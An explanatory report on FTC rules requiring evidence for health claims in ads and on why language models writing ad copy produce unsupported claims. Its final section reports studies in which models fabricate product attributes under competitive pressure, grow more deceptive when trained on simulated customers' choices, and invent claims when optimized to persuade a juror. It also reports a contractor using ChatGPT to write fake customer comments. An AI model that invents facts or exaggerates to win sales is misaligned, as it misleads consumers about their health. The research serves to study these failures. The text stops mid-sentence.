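# AI-generated advertising and the evidence required for health claims

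## What is a health claim, and what does it mean to substantiate one?

A health claim here means any statement or suggestion in an ad that a product affects health, treats a condition or is safe. Food-labelling law uses the term more narrowly, for statements that tie an ingredient to a particular disease. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, requires advertisers to have evidence for a health claim before publishing it. Lawyers call this evidence substantiation. US consumer-protection law applies to AI-generated ads, whose text, images or video come from generative software (most often a large language model), just as it applies to ads that people write.

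*LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (Liu, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical ad-writing tool, Amazon's MarketingFM. It takes a search keyword, retrieves the titles and descriptions of matching products, and has a language model write headlines and short descriptions from them. *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (2025) describes a system that starts earlier in the process, by drafting the claims themselves, and uses a small model to simulate consumers' first reactions.

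Asked to advertise a multivitamin, a tool of this kind might write a line such as this:

> Packed with essential vitamins and minerals for energy and health.

Part of the claim is easy to support. If the product contains essential vitamins and minerals, an analysis of the contents will show it. The phrase "for energy and health" is harder to support. Many buyers would take it to mean that a tired person will feel less tired, though it doesn't say so. If that reading is reasonable, the seller needs scientific evidence that the product has this effect.

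The FTC staff's *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, issued in December 2022, gives the example of a company that advertises a multivitamin as a way to eliminate a mineral deficiency that causes fatigue. Fewer than 2% of the ad's audience have the deficiency, so even if the product eliminates it, the staff would have the company make clear that only those few people are likely to feel any difference. The guidance doesn't have the force of law, and following it gives no immunity, but the staff drew on more than 200 cases that the agency had settled or adjudicated since 1998.

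### How the FTC reads an ad

An express claim is what the words of an ad state outright. An implied claim is what reasonable consumers take from the ad even though its words don't state it. Advertisers are equally responsible for both, so a company can't hint at a benefit that it couldn't claim directly.

The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) defines an ad as deceptive if it contains a statement or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and that is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The Commission treats claims that significantly involve health or safety as material, so health cases are mostly about what consumers understood and what evidence the company had.

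The "reasonable consumer" in this test need not be an expert, but sellers are not liable for every foolish misreading. In an example the 1983 statement borrows from an older case, a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a baker in Ohio can still sell it under that name. A reading can be reasonable, though, without being the only one or the most common one. If an ad has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. A reading counts if a "significant minority" of consumers share it, and the Commission has accepted figures from 10% to 22% as enough. The Commission also judges an ad from the standpoint of its audience. Terminally ill people may be unusually open to a promise of a cure, while doctors reading a drug ad know more than the general public.

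Consumers take in an ad as a whole, and the FTC evaluates it the same way. It looks at the net impression, which is the meaning that the text, product name and images convey together. The 1983 statement quotes a phrase for this, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately".

The guidance uses an invented herbal supplement called "Cold Away" as an example. According to the ad copy, the product strengthens the immune system and so helps keep the nose and throat healthy in the "winter season". The pictures show people sneezing and coughing. The copy contains no promise that the buyer will catch fewer colds, but the FTC's staff conclude that consumers would likely take the ad to mean that the product helps prevent colds, and the company would need evidence for that claim.

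The staff say that even if the company renamed the product and deleted the pictures, the sentence about nose and throat health in winter would likely convey cold prevention by itself. A healthy nose and throat is a normal state of the body, but "winter season" gives the reader a reason to worry about colds. A search for disease names would miss this claim because the sentence contains none.

An ad can make a claim through pictures while relying even less on the copy. In another of the staff's examples, a magazine ad for a children's drink shows the straw curling around a child to form a barrier while another child sneezes toward her. The image likely implies that the drink protects against colds. Doctors in lab coats, molecular diagrams and a stack of journals in a weight-loss brochure likely imply clinical proof.

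The test depends on what consumers understand, not what the writer meant, so it applies unchanged to copy that no person wrote. When there is a dispute about what consumers understand, surveys and copy tests, in which researchers show people an ad and ask what they took from it, can settle it. But the Commission often finds a claim clear enough from the ad itself that it doesn't need them.

The staff sometimes look beyond what an ad states or implies. In one example, an ad promotes nasal strips that, on good evidence, reduce the sound of snoring. Snoring is a symptom of sleep apnea, a dangerous condition, and the staff would call the ad deceptive unless it adequately disclosed that the strips don't treat it. Lawyers at the firm Covington found this noteworthy because the ad made no express or implied claim about sleep apnea.

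### False claims and unsubstantiated claims

An ad must be truthful and not misleading, and the advertiser must have adequate support for every objective claim, express or implied, before the ad runs. An advertiser without that support breaks the rule even if the claim is true.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Regarding Advertising Substantiation* (1984) explains why companies need evidence for objective claims about their products. Consumers assume that a company making such a claim has a reasonable basis for it, and they would be less likely to rely on the claim if they knew the company had none. A company that makes one without evidence has therefore misled people about its grounds, even if the claim turns out to be true. The rule also covers implied claims, including ones the company didn't think it was making, because the Commission expects firms to be aware of the reasonable readings of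 their own ads.

A company that advertises in March that its powder shortens colds, with no study behind the claim, breaks the law in March even if a good trial in September shows that the powder works. The FTC has written that filing a complaint is often inappropriate once later evidence proves a claim true, and that late evidence may also justify a narrower order. But the FTC has discretion over both, and the company has no right to leniency. The FTC doesn't approve ads in advance, so the advertiser must decide for itself whether its evidence is adequate before publishing. If the agency asks for the evidence, it does so afterwards, usually in a nonpublic letter or a formal demand.

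The agency's charges reflect this difference. In 2026 it brought a case against the seller of TruHeight, a line of supplements marketed as making children and teenagers taller. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Vanilla Chip LLC*, alleges that the growth claims "were false or misadleading, or were not substantiated at the time". With that wording, the agency doesn't have to show that the supplements don't work. A separate count alleges that the company falsely advertised the effect as proven by clinical tests. A claim of clinical proof is about the evidence itself, so it is false if the company lacks that proof. The company and its two owners settled, and the final order requires them to pay $750,000 and bars them from making false or unsupported health claims.

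AI-written copy often makes unsubstantiated claims. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), a paper on checking AI-generated product videos, includes a suitcase ad whose narration promised "unbreakable" resilience, although the seller's product record described the shell only as scratch-resistant and tough. Comparing the script with the record doesn't show whether the shell can break, but it does show that the record doesn't support the claim. A drop test might. For health benefits, the FTC expects "competent and reliable scientific evidence", which generally means randomized controlled trials, studies that assign people by chance to the product or to a comparison.

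The rule doesn't cover language that makes no objective claim. The Commission generally leaves alone matters of taste and obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, which lawyers call puffery. But this exemption is limited. A company that sold a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" argued that the phrase was puffery and lost, because it lent weight to the company's other inflated claims.

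### Two agencies, and the "supports immunity" problem

Supplement sellers often work from the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead of the FTC's. Under a 1971 agreement, the FDA takes primary responsibility for labelling, which includes the package, the insert and promotional material at the point of sale, and the FTC takes primary responsibility for advertising. The FDA also oversees the advertising of prescription drugs. Labelling and advertising can overlap online, where a web page that lets people buy a supplement counts as both. The agreement also doesn't stop the FTC from pursuing a deceptive label.

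FDA law sorts claims into categories. A statement that a product treats a disease can lead the FDA to treat the product as a drug. A "structure/function" claim describes an effect on the normal body, such as "calcium builds strong bones" or "supports immunity". The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 lets a supplement company put such a claim on a label without FDA approval. The company must notify the agency and print a disclaimer that the FDA has not evaluated the statement and that the product is not meant to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease. In December 2025 the FDA told the industry that it was considering dropping the requirement to repeat the disclaimer on every label panel that carries such a claim.

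Structure/function wording does not reduce the evidence a seller needs. The FDA requires substantiation before the claim is made, and the FTC does not recognize the category. The 1994 act did not change the FTC's statute, and for both "supports immunity" and "prevents flu" the agency asks what consumers take the claim to mean and whether the company has evidence for that meaning.

Survey evidence suggests that consumers, too, infer disease benefits from claims that mention only an organ or its function. *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements* (Assadourian, Peterson and Navar, 2025) reports two randomized surveys of 4,403 US adults in total. In one, each person saw a label for an invented supplement, Viadin H, with one of four phrases. About 40% of those who saw "Heart Health" or "Supports Heart Function" thought the product likely to reduce the risk of a heart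 attack, compared with 20% to 23% of those who saw "Brain Health" or "Supports Cognitive Function". Beliefs about cancer and osteoporosis differed little between the labels, so the phrases led people to expect benefits for particular diseases.

The gap of 17 to 20 points falls inside the range that the Commission has treated as a significant minority. The match is only suggestive, because the researchers tested bare labels rather than ads and gave respondents a list of diseases to rate, which probably put diseases in some people's minds. Still, the results are evidence against a seller's claim that "heart health" has nothing to do with heart attacks.

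### Why "may" and "promising" don't help

In the other survey, a claim hedged with "may" left people about as convinced as an unhedged one. Respondents saw a fish oil label with no health claim, the phrase "supports heart health", or the FDA-permitted wording that fish oil "may reduce risk of coronary heart disease", which came with a fuller statement about inconclusive research in smaller type on the back. The share who thought the product likely to reduce the risk of a heart attack was 54% with no claim, 62.5% with "supports heart health", and 60% with "may reduce risk".

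The FTC's staff also consider "may" and "helps" too vague to limit a claim, and say consumers tend to take "promising", "preliminary" or "pilot" as good news about a product. In the staff's example, a company has two flawed studies on cholesterol and advertises "promising, preliminary" research that its supplement "may be effective". The staff think these hedges, though accurate, are unlikely to convey how weak the studies are. Commissioner Ohlhausen was less sure. She agreed with the result when the Commission ruled against the pomegranate juice company POM Wonderful on this point, but wanted consumer evidence on how people read the qualifiers in certain ads.

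Disclaimers also fail when they contradict the claim beside them. The staff describe a phone app sold as an acne treatment, with a notice in the same type size saying it is for entertainment only. The notice doesn't correct the claim. Similarly, the FDA disclaimer, however prominent, doesn't make it acceptable to advertise a supplement as a treatment for diabetes.

A blunt qualification can keep an ad from misleading people. The staff think a tea company could probably describe its product as an ancient digestive remedy if it added, just as prominently, "There is no scientific evidence that it works." If the company then prints a testimonial from a customer whose stomach felt better immediately, the ad again gives the net impression that the tea works.

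Few copywriters would choose to write a sentence like that, and search ads have little space for it. MarketingFM must keep its headlines under 30 characters, so Liu and colleagues have a language model write longer versions and then summarize them. The FTC warned in 1983 that accurate text further down may not correct a misleading headline, because reasonable consumers may glance only at the headline. If no effective disclosure fits, FTC staff advise changing the claim or leaving it out.

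## How much evidence does a health claim need?

The FTC expects more evidence for a claim when a false version could do more harm and when buyers would find it harder to check. The Commission first set out the factors it weighs in a 1972 case involving the drug company Pfizer, and lawyers still call them the Pfizer factors. The FTC's staff list five in the 2022 guidance:

- the type of product, since anything related to health or safety generally needs a relatively high level of support
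- the type of claim, with a stricter standard where buyers can't easily judge the result themselves
- the benefits of a truthful claim, weighed together with the cost and feasibility of testing it
- the consequences of a false claim, for people's health and for their wallets
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

For the multivitamin sold "for energy and health", most of these factors favor requiring strong evidence. Tiredness comes and goes on its own and may respond to a placebo, so a buyer who feels more energetic after two weeks can't tell whether the vitamins helped. Someone whose fatigue comes from an illness might take the vitamins and put off seeing a doctor. Cost is the factor most likely to help the seller, because a trial may cost more than a small company earns from the product. The staff don't want high costs to keep useful information from consumers,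 but they don't accept the expense of research as a reason to skip the evidence.

For health products, the factors lead to a standard called competent and reliable scientific evidence. Under the current definition, experts in the relevant disease, condition or bodily function must have conducted and evaluated the research objectively, and their profession must generally accept such research as accurate and reliable. The evidence must also be good enough and plentiful enough to show that the claim is true in light of all the relevant research, so a company can't rely only on favorable studies.

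### Which evidence counts

If an ad describes the evidence for its claim, the advertiser needs at least that evidence. In one of the staff's examples, an advertiser cites "Nobel Prize-Winning" research and $5 million of research by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The prize was for an unrelated use of the ingredient, and the NIH research was on the ingredient's safety, not its effectiveness. These statements are deceptive even if the advertiser has other research that proves the benefit.

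The ordinary standard still applies to an ad that mentions no research. The staff consider randomized controlled trials the most reliable evidence and think experts would generally require them to support a claimed health benefit. They set no minimum number of trials, but they give more weight to a result that independent researchers have repeated, since this makes it less likely that a hidden bias in the first study produced it.

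In an observational study, researchers record what people already eat or take and compare their health. People who take a supplement may be healthier because they also exercise more, so such a study can show an association but can't prove what caused it. The FTC accepts high-quality observational evidence only if a trial isn't feasible and experts in the field consider the evidence an acceptable substitute. FTC staff give the example of a supplement for preserving vision into old age. Two large studies link its ingredient to better sight in people over 70, biologists have a plausible explanation, and a trial would take at least ten years. If experts accept this kind of evidence and nothing contradicts it, the staff consider the claim supported, as long as the ad doesn't suggest quick results.

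The same kind of evidence is not enough in the staff's example of a cholesterol supplement. Studies link foods rich in a nutrient to lower cholesterol, but something else in the foods could be responsible, and the company could feasibly test the nutrient itself.

Animal and cell studies can provide background, but FTC staff don't accept them for a health claim without human trials. Customer testimonials and satisfaction surveys are never enough. Even if a survey accurately finds that 75% of buyers report a better memory, it isn't evidence that the product helps memory. As a federal appeals court explained in a 2008 case about a bracelet sold for pain relief, a wearer whose pain fades might have felt the same improvement without the bracelet. The staff apply the same reasoning to doctors' impressions of their own patients.

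A testimonial can also create a claim that needs support. In another example, a woman truthfully reports losing 16 pounds in eight weeks, while a good trial found that people lost an average of only four pounds more than with a placebo. The staff don't think a fine-print "results not typical" corrects the impression. They would want the trial's average figures in prominent type right beside the quote.

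### What makes a trial good enough

POM Wonderful, the pomegranate juice company, and its owners spent more than $35 million on medical research, sponsoring over 100 studies at 44 institutions, but the company still lost its case against the FTC. Judge Srinivasan (2015) described the studies in detail in *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC*, his opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington. Several of them fail tests that FTC staff now list in their guidance.

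A trial needs a control group of people who don't get the product, so that researchers can see what would have happened without it. One POM study had none. Its 46 participants, who had already been treated for prostate cancer, drank the juice every day. Their "PSA doubling time", a measure of how fast prostate tumor cells grow, lengthened from 15 months to 54. But the lead researcher noted that it commonly lengthens after surgery or radiation whether or not a patient drinks juice. POM's press release didn't mention this.

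A control group is useful only if researchers compare the treatment group's results with it. FTC staff describe a 90-day study of a protein shake in 200 people with osteoarthritis. Those who drank the shake improved significantly, but those who got the placebo also improved. The difference between the groups wasn't significant, so the study doesn't support a claim that the shake works.

Randomization usually makes the groups similar at the start, but in a small trial chance can still leave them unequal. POM advertised a 17% improvement in blood flow to the heart from a trial of 45 patients, but the placebo group had begun with significantly worse blood flow. The trial also found no significant difference on two of its three blood-flow measures. The staff also expect double blinding, so that neither the participants nor the researchers know who is getting the product. Where that isn't feasible,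 researchers should keep as much hidden as they can.

To judge whether a difference might be due to chance, researchers calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the product had no effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. POM tested its juice on 53 men with erectile dysfunction, who drank juice for four weeks and a placebo for four weeks. On a single unvalidated question, 47% reported improvement with juice and 32% with the placebo, with a p-value of 0.058. On a validated 15-question test, the p-value was 0.72. POM publicized the first result and omitted the second.

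Companies can also get a significant result by chance if they measure many outcomes. The staff describe a brain-stimulation device that beat the control on one of eight measures of depression. If the device did nothing and the measures were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The measures overlap in practice, so the true figure would be lower, but the staff still won't accept the one good result without a statistical correction. They are just as wary of benefits that researchers find by searching subgroups after the trial ends.

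A statistically significant effect must also be big enough to matter to the buyer. A large enough trial of a diet pill can detect a real weight loss of a few ounces, which is too little to justify buying the pill.

POM's heart research shows why the staff look at all the evidence together. In the first study, ten patients with narrowed neck arteries drank pomegranate juice for a year and nine did not. The thickness of the artery wall, an indicator of plaque, fell by up to 30% in the juice group and rose 9% in the other. Researchers then ran two larger randomized trials, with 73 and 289 patients, and found no significant difference between juice and placebo. POM delayed publication of the larger trial's results. In 2008 and 2009 it spent $1 million on a campaign that promoted the 30% figure and mentioned neither trial.

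Sound research may also be about a different product from the one advertised. In 2011 the FTC settled a case with the supplement company NBTY over claims that 100 milligrams of DHA, an omega-3 fat, helps children's brains and eyes develop. Its supplement contained 100 micrograms, a thousandth as much. A person or language model given only the ingredient's name can't detect this mismatch.

### Are randomized trials always necessary?

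Industry lawyers object most to the staff's statement that claims of health benefits will "as a general matter" need randomized human trials. The guidance replaced a 1998 guide for supplement sellers that called the standard "flexible" and set no formula for the number or type of studies. Lawyers at King & Spalding note in *It's Not Just for Dietary Supplements Anymore* that the 1998 guide left room for animal and laboratory results, particularly where scientists widely accepted them as substitutes for human research.

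The staff accept observational evidence in cases like the vision supplement, so Kelley Drye's *Misguided* overstates the change when it argues that they now accept only randomized trials. A commentary on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, emphasizes that the 1998 guide's main principle was what experts in the field would consider adequate. The staff still ask that question, but they now expect the answer to be a randomized trial. Lawyers at Keller and Heckman argue in *FTC's Clinical Trial Requirement Threatens Food Claim Rules* that the staff's position threatens the separate rules for claims under the food and drug law that the FDA enforces.

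The definition of competent and reliable scientific evidence has also narrowed. The older version allowed "other evidence based on the expertise of professionals in the relevant area", while the current one covers only tests, analyses, research and studies. The current version also adds a requirement to consider the whole body of research. That requirement predates 2022, since the FTC included it in its 2013 order against POM.

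That order also barred POM from claiming that a product treats or prevents a disease without at least two randomized trials. The appeals court upheld a requirement of one trial but struck down the blanket requirement of two. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2015) highlighted the court's First Amendment reasoning that trials are expensive and that always requiring a second could keep consumers from learning that a product helps against a serious disease. The consumer group Public Citizen, which had filed a brief supporting the FTC, defended the agency's preference for trials as a way to protect consumers from misleading disease claims while still letting companies use developing science.

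The court was ruling on disease claims by a company that had repeatedly misdescribed its research. It didn't decide what evidence a seller needs to advertise that a product "supports digestion".

A claim of that type reached a New Jersey federal court in the same year. Bayer sold Phillips' Colon Health, a probiotic supplement, claiming it "helps defend against occasional constipation, diarrhea, gas and bloating". An earlier settlement required Bayer to have competent and reliable scientific evidence for its supplement claims, and the government asked the court to hold the company in contempt. The government's expert said the claim required randomized, placebo-controlled, double-blind trials of the specific product in the people the ads addressed. Bayer had produced nearly 100 scientific articles as evidence, and two experts testified for it.

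In *United States of America v. Bayer Corporation*, Judge Linares (2015) ruled for Bayer after a seven-day hearing. He relied heavily on the 1998 guide and concluded that the standard did not require randomized trials. He also found that the government had not proved any implied disease claim, because it offered no consumer survey or expert evidence on how people read the ads.

The FTC's staff consider the ruling narrow, and their guidance cites two later decisions by other federal courts that declined to follow it. The case does have limited reach, because the government had to prove contempt by "clear and convincing evidence", a high bar, and the judge was interpreting one settlement that used the older definition. But both later decisions were about weight-loss claims, so they don't show that a mild claim about digestion needs a clinical trial.

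The FTC has sometimes sounded more flexible than its guidance. In 2023, the agency told an industry meeting that not all claims need clinical trials, according to NutraIngredients-USA's *FTC 'clarifies' claims substantiation of Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2023). Its 2025 order against NextMed, a telehealth company that sold weight-loss programs, is also less strict about the form of the evidence than the two-trial order against POM.

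A company that claims its product treats a disease or causes weight loss should expect to need at least one good randomized trial. The requirement for milder claims is less certain, and a dispute would probably depend on what experts in the field say they would accept.

### What binds an advertiser

The FTC Act binds every advertiser under the FTC's jurisdiction. It prohibits deceptive practices and false advertisements for products such as foods and drugs, but it doesn't mention randomized trials. Courts interpret the act. Commission orders bind the companies and people they name, and the FTC can seek a civil penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation of a final consent order. The 2022 guidance and the 1984 policy statement describe how the agency interprets the law, but they aren't binding in the same way.

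Xlear, a Utah company that sells nasal sprays containing the sweetener xylitol, sued the FTC in June 2025 to have the agency's substantiation requirement declared unlawful. The FTC had sued Xlear in 2021 over COVID-19 claims and dropped the case in March 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Hygiene Product Company Sues FTC Over Health Claim Requirements* (2025), Xlear argued that the FTC Act has never made a claim illegal merely because the FTC considers it "unsubstantiated". The FTC has long held that such a claim misleads consumers about the evidence behind it.

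A federal judge dismissed Xlear's suit as premature in July 2026, without deciding who was right. According to the law professor Tushnet (2026) in *challenge to FTC's substantiation requirement isn't yet ripe*, the judge ruled that Xlear couldn't point to a definite FTC position on ads it hadn't yet run. The judge also reasoned that the 1984 statement and similar policies don't have the force of law, so they don't determine anyone's rights or obligations.

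Xlear had relied on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Gordon, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Xlear Challenge to FTC Health Claims Substantiation Standard Dismissed*, think this argument is more likely to return when another company defends itself against the FTC. Tushnet notes that it is already ripe in a Texas case about the advertising of gender-affirming care.

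In a case about TurboTax ads, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that the Constitution requires the FTC to litigate false-advertising cases in federal court instead of before its own judges. Lawyers at Simpson Thacher expect companies elsewhere to raise the same objection (*The Ad Standard Monthly Update April 2026*, 2026). The ruling changes who decides a contested case, but not how much evidence a claim needs.

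The 2022 guidance was still in place in August 2026, according to Gordon and colleagues. In September the FTC withdrew a different document, a 2021 statement about data breaches by health apps. Its *Rescission of Policy Statement* cites a policy of avoiding unnecessary guidance, so the FTC could withdraw the health guidance too. If it did, sellers would lose the staff's worked examples, but court decisions requiring evidence for health claims would remain.

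### One study of 32 participants

The FTC's case against TruHeight, a brand of supplements marketed as making children taller, shows how the agency assesses a single study. The company relied mainly on a study it had sponsored, which measured the growth of 32 participants over six months. The FTC alleges in its complaint that the study was too small and too short, lacked proper randomization, failed to control for sleep and nutrition, and tested only one product.

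Children grow at different speeds, with or without supplements. If the researchers split the 32 participants evenly, each group had 16, and a few teenagers in a growth spurt could have shifted a group's average. Proper randomization and a larger sample would have made this less likely. Six months is also a short study to support an ad that promises to "Help your child grow taller!", because a child who grows faster for half a year may not be any taller as an adult.

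Sleep and diet can affect growth, so the researchers needed to know whether one group slept or ate better. TruHeight's $120 "Max Height Kit" included sleep gummies and a protein shake, which suggests that the company considered both factors relevant. The complaint lists eleven products in the line, and a test of one can't show that the other ten work.

TruHeight settled, so no court tested these allegations. The final order imposes a $4 million judgment, but the company and its owners pay only $750,000 because they couldn't afford the full amount (FTC, 2026). Eden Stelmach, one of the owners, said the process was challenging but had made TruHeight "a better company" (Stern, 2026, *FTC finalizes TruHeight order over supplement growth claims*).

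According to the complaint, a contractor also ran about 176 fake Facebook and Instagram accounts for the company and used ChatGPT to write their comments. Some of the sample comments the contractor sent the owners were written as customers' accounts of using the products. Even real customers' reports of growth wouldn't have provided the missing evidence, and the invented reports only repeated the unsupported claim.

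Chairman Andrew Ferguson and Commissioner Mark Meador discussed the study in a statement published with the FTC's *TruHeight; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2026). They relied on the 1984 policy statement and on court and Commission decisions, most of which required clinical trials, and didn't cite the 2022 guidance. In a footnote, they declined to say whether a single company-sponsored study could ever be enough, but said the Commission may consider conflicts of interest and whether other researchers have replicated the result.

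The staff's guidance includes a more favorable example. A supplement maker sponsors a 12-week, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial of its product in 100 people over 65 and finds a dramatic improvement in joint flexibility. Independent researchers in Europe have found similar results in several large trials of a similar formulation, and an outside expert has reviewed that work. The staff think this evidence likely supports the claim, but they don't say whether the company's trial would be enough on its own.

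## Why do language models write health claims that have no support?

A seller with a good trial can still publish an unsupported claim, because the language model that writes its ads may never receive the trial or may overstate its results. Language models fill gaps in thin product data, imitate the exaggerated ads in their training text, and drop qualifiers when the prompt asks for short, persuasive copy. The seller then keeps the versions that win the most clicks or sales, which can favor stronger claims.

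### Filling gaps in the product data

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, given the prompt and the text so far. Suppose a user asks for the benefits of a multivitamin, and the product record lists only "60 tablets, 13 vitamins, 8 minerals". The record gives no benefits, but "vitamins" often appears near "energy" and "immune support" in the model's training text, so the model is likely to write those words. This process does not include checking for a study, and the resulting sentence reads as smoothly as one supported by a trial.

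Product records often contain little information. Amazon's tools write titles and descriptions from a short input from the seller, according to *Marrying Pricing and Advertising with LLMs* (2026). A longer record may not provide much more evidence of health benefits, because a seller's own description is also marketing copy.

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues had language models act as merchants in a simulated marketplace. Each product had a fixed list of true attributes. A model saw only some of them, along with its rivals' listings, and then wrote its own listing. The team counted an added attribute as fabricated only if it was missing from the full list. Under competitive pressure, the models fabricated attributes in 63% to 80% of listings, even though the prompt told them to be honest. The team gives "clinically tested" as an example of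 what a merchant model may invent.

Real ad systems can overclaim much less often. Reviewers checked 150,000 ads from Amazon's MarketingFM and rejected 2.79%. Overclaiming accounted for 13.92% of those rejections, which is about 580 ads, or 0.4% of the total. Reviewers rejected 15% of the ads from an earlier version, which retrieved less relevant products. For the keyword "Stanley Cup", it wrote about hockey when shoppers wanted the drinking cups. Liu and colleagues fixed most of this problem by giving the model the products that shoppers actually see for each keyword.

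Neither figure measures how often models write unsupported health claims. The simulated merchants competed for buyers who preferred longer lists of attractive features, which probably pushed the rate up. Amazon's reviewers checked ads against marketing guidelines, not scientific evidence, and a recheck of a sample found that 3% of the ads they accepted should have failed. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of how often current models add unsupported health benefits to ad copy.

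Models' built-in safeguards may not catch unsupported health claims. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues, who ran 3.4 million prompts through 20 models. In the study, safety filters couldn't reliably separate true health claims from fabricated ones written in familiar clinical language.

### Imitating exaggerated ads

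Language models may learn much of what they write about supplements from people selling them. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* reports that 72.7% of the 3,081 sources Microsoft's Copilot cited when asked about supplements were unverified websites. The researchers think similar pages in the training data make models less accurate on this subject. That is plausible, but they counted the pages Copilot cited, not those in its training data.

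Human copywriters often strengthen health claims. In European supplement ads, they frequently change permitted wording such as "may help" to "reduces" or "improves", according to *Consumer Trust and Attitudes Towards Advertisements for Dietary Supplements*. A model trained on these ads learns the stronger verbs as the normal wording.

Training a model to imitate ads can teach it to invent details even if the ads were accurate. A copywriter may write "clinically shown" because of a study that the product record doesn't mention. If the training data includes the record and the ad but not the study, the model learns to add claims that aren't in the record, and it makes the same kind of claim for a product that has no study.

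Property listings offer some evidence of this. Companies often fine-tune a model by training it further on examples of the writing they want. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compares listings by human realtors with listings by two models, one fine-tuned on realtors' listings. The realtors and the fine-tuned model got more details wrong than the other model, which tended to repeat the facts it was given. However, some of the details counted as wrong were only vague descriptions, and the paper acknowledges that it is debatable whether these are errors.

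The problem predates today's chatbots. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising*, a survey by Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang (2023), cites a 2022 finding that roughly 5% to 10% of generated ad texts contained invented details. It also describes how one team reduced the problem by deleting training ads that made claims missing from the advertiser's web page and applying the same filter to the generated text. The resulting ads were much more faithful to the page, which suggests the training ads were part of the cause.

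### Short and persuasive

One favorable example in the FTC staff's guidance is a 12-week trial that found better joint flexibility in people over 65. A careful headline would be "Improved joint flexibility in people over 65 after 12 weeks", which has 59 characters. A search ad headline allows about 30. "Improves Joint Flexibility" fits, but a 40-year-old may expect a benefit that the trial didn't test at that age, and may expect it within days.

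The software has followed its instructions here, because a summary keeps the main point and cuts the details. In a health claim, those details often determine whether the evidence fits the claim. Cutting the age group and the 12-week period probably does more damage than cutting "may", since consumers hardly notice "may".

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a test in which chatbots recommended books, some of them sponsored. When told to persuade, the models used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others, and they added caveats and warnings mainly to the books that weren't sponsored. Fabrication was only 3 points more common for sponsored books. These differences almost disappeared when the models had no instruction to persuade.

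A request for persuasive copy may produce few invented facts but a great deal of exaggeration. That is mostly harmless in an ad for a novel, where "unforgettable" is a matter of taste, but "powerful relief" on a joint supplement is a health claim. Persuasion is also a normal aim for these tools. *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* describes Procter and Gamble's Claim Advisor, which is meant to produce compliant claims but also draws on market research to make them more persuasive.

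### Rewarding clicks and sales

In *Algorithmic Copywriting* (2019), Microsoft researchers Youngmann, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues collected 114,000 ads that had run beside search results for symptoms and preventive care. For each search, they paired ads that got fewer clicks with ads that got more, and trained a network to turn the first kind into the second. They replaced the names of conditions and treatments with a placeholder, so the network learned a sales style that it could apply to any illness.

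One of the original ads offered the "best remedy for cough". The rewritten version promised an "effective" remedy "that can help you" and added a blank for a number. The researchers suggested that advertisers could fill such blanks with the most common number in the data, which was 10. In a live test with 20 ads, the rewrites got 32% more clicks on average than the originals. The training included no check on whether the remedies worked. The researchers mainly wanted to help health authorities and expected people to correct the output before publishing it.

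*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a Stanford study, examined how this kind of reward affects honesty. Two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, wrote sales pitches for electronics based on descriptions from Amazon. The prompt asked for pitches that stayed true to the description. For each product, a model wrote two pitches, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. The customers were copies of a small OpenAI model, each playing a different character, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

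The researchers then trained the model on the winning pitches and discarded the losers. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. Afterwards, GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, judged whether pitches for 1,024 new products involved deceptive practices. The sales gain in the table is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, in percentage points above 50%.

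| Model | Training | Pitches judged deceptive | Gain in simulated sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 0.91% | – |
| Qwen | Customers' choices | 1.43% | 0.1 points |
| Qwen | Choices and comments | 1.27% | 0.5 points |
| Llama | None | 2.28% | – |
| Llama | Customers' choices | 2.41% | 6.3 points |
| Llama | Choices and comments | 2.60% | 5.9 points |

One product was a case for a Garmin watch. The untrained model didn't mention the case's material. After training on choices, it wrote "high-quality materials", and after training on comments as well, it wrote that the case was silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

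The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these two Llama results come from different training methods. The 14% is a relative increase, from about 23 deceptive pitches to about 27. When the researchers repeated the test on the untrained Llama's pitches, the share GPT-4o judged deceptive varied by more than that, from 1.76% to 2.54%. Qwen had the largest relative increase in deception but sold almost nothing extra, so the experiment doesn't show that deceptive pitches were the ones that sold.

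However, El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers defined by age, income and education, and deception rose in all eight comparisons across the two audiences. They also showed pairs of Llama's pitches to 38 people, who preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices (56%). These people judged whole pitches, so we can't tell whether they liked the unsupported claims.

Later experiments found larger effects in some settings and no clear effect in others. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to argue for the prosecution in historical cases from London's Old Bailey court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the team could check every statement. The training's only real goal was to make a simulated juror more confident of guilt. With a stubborn juror, invented claims rose from about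 one per case to more than six.

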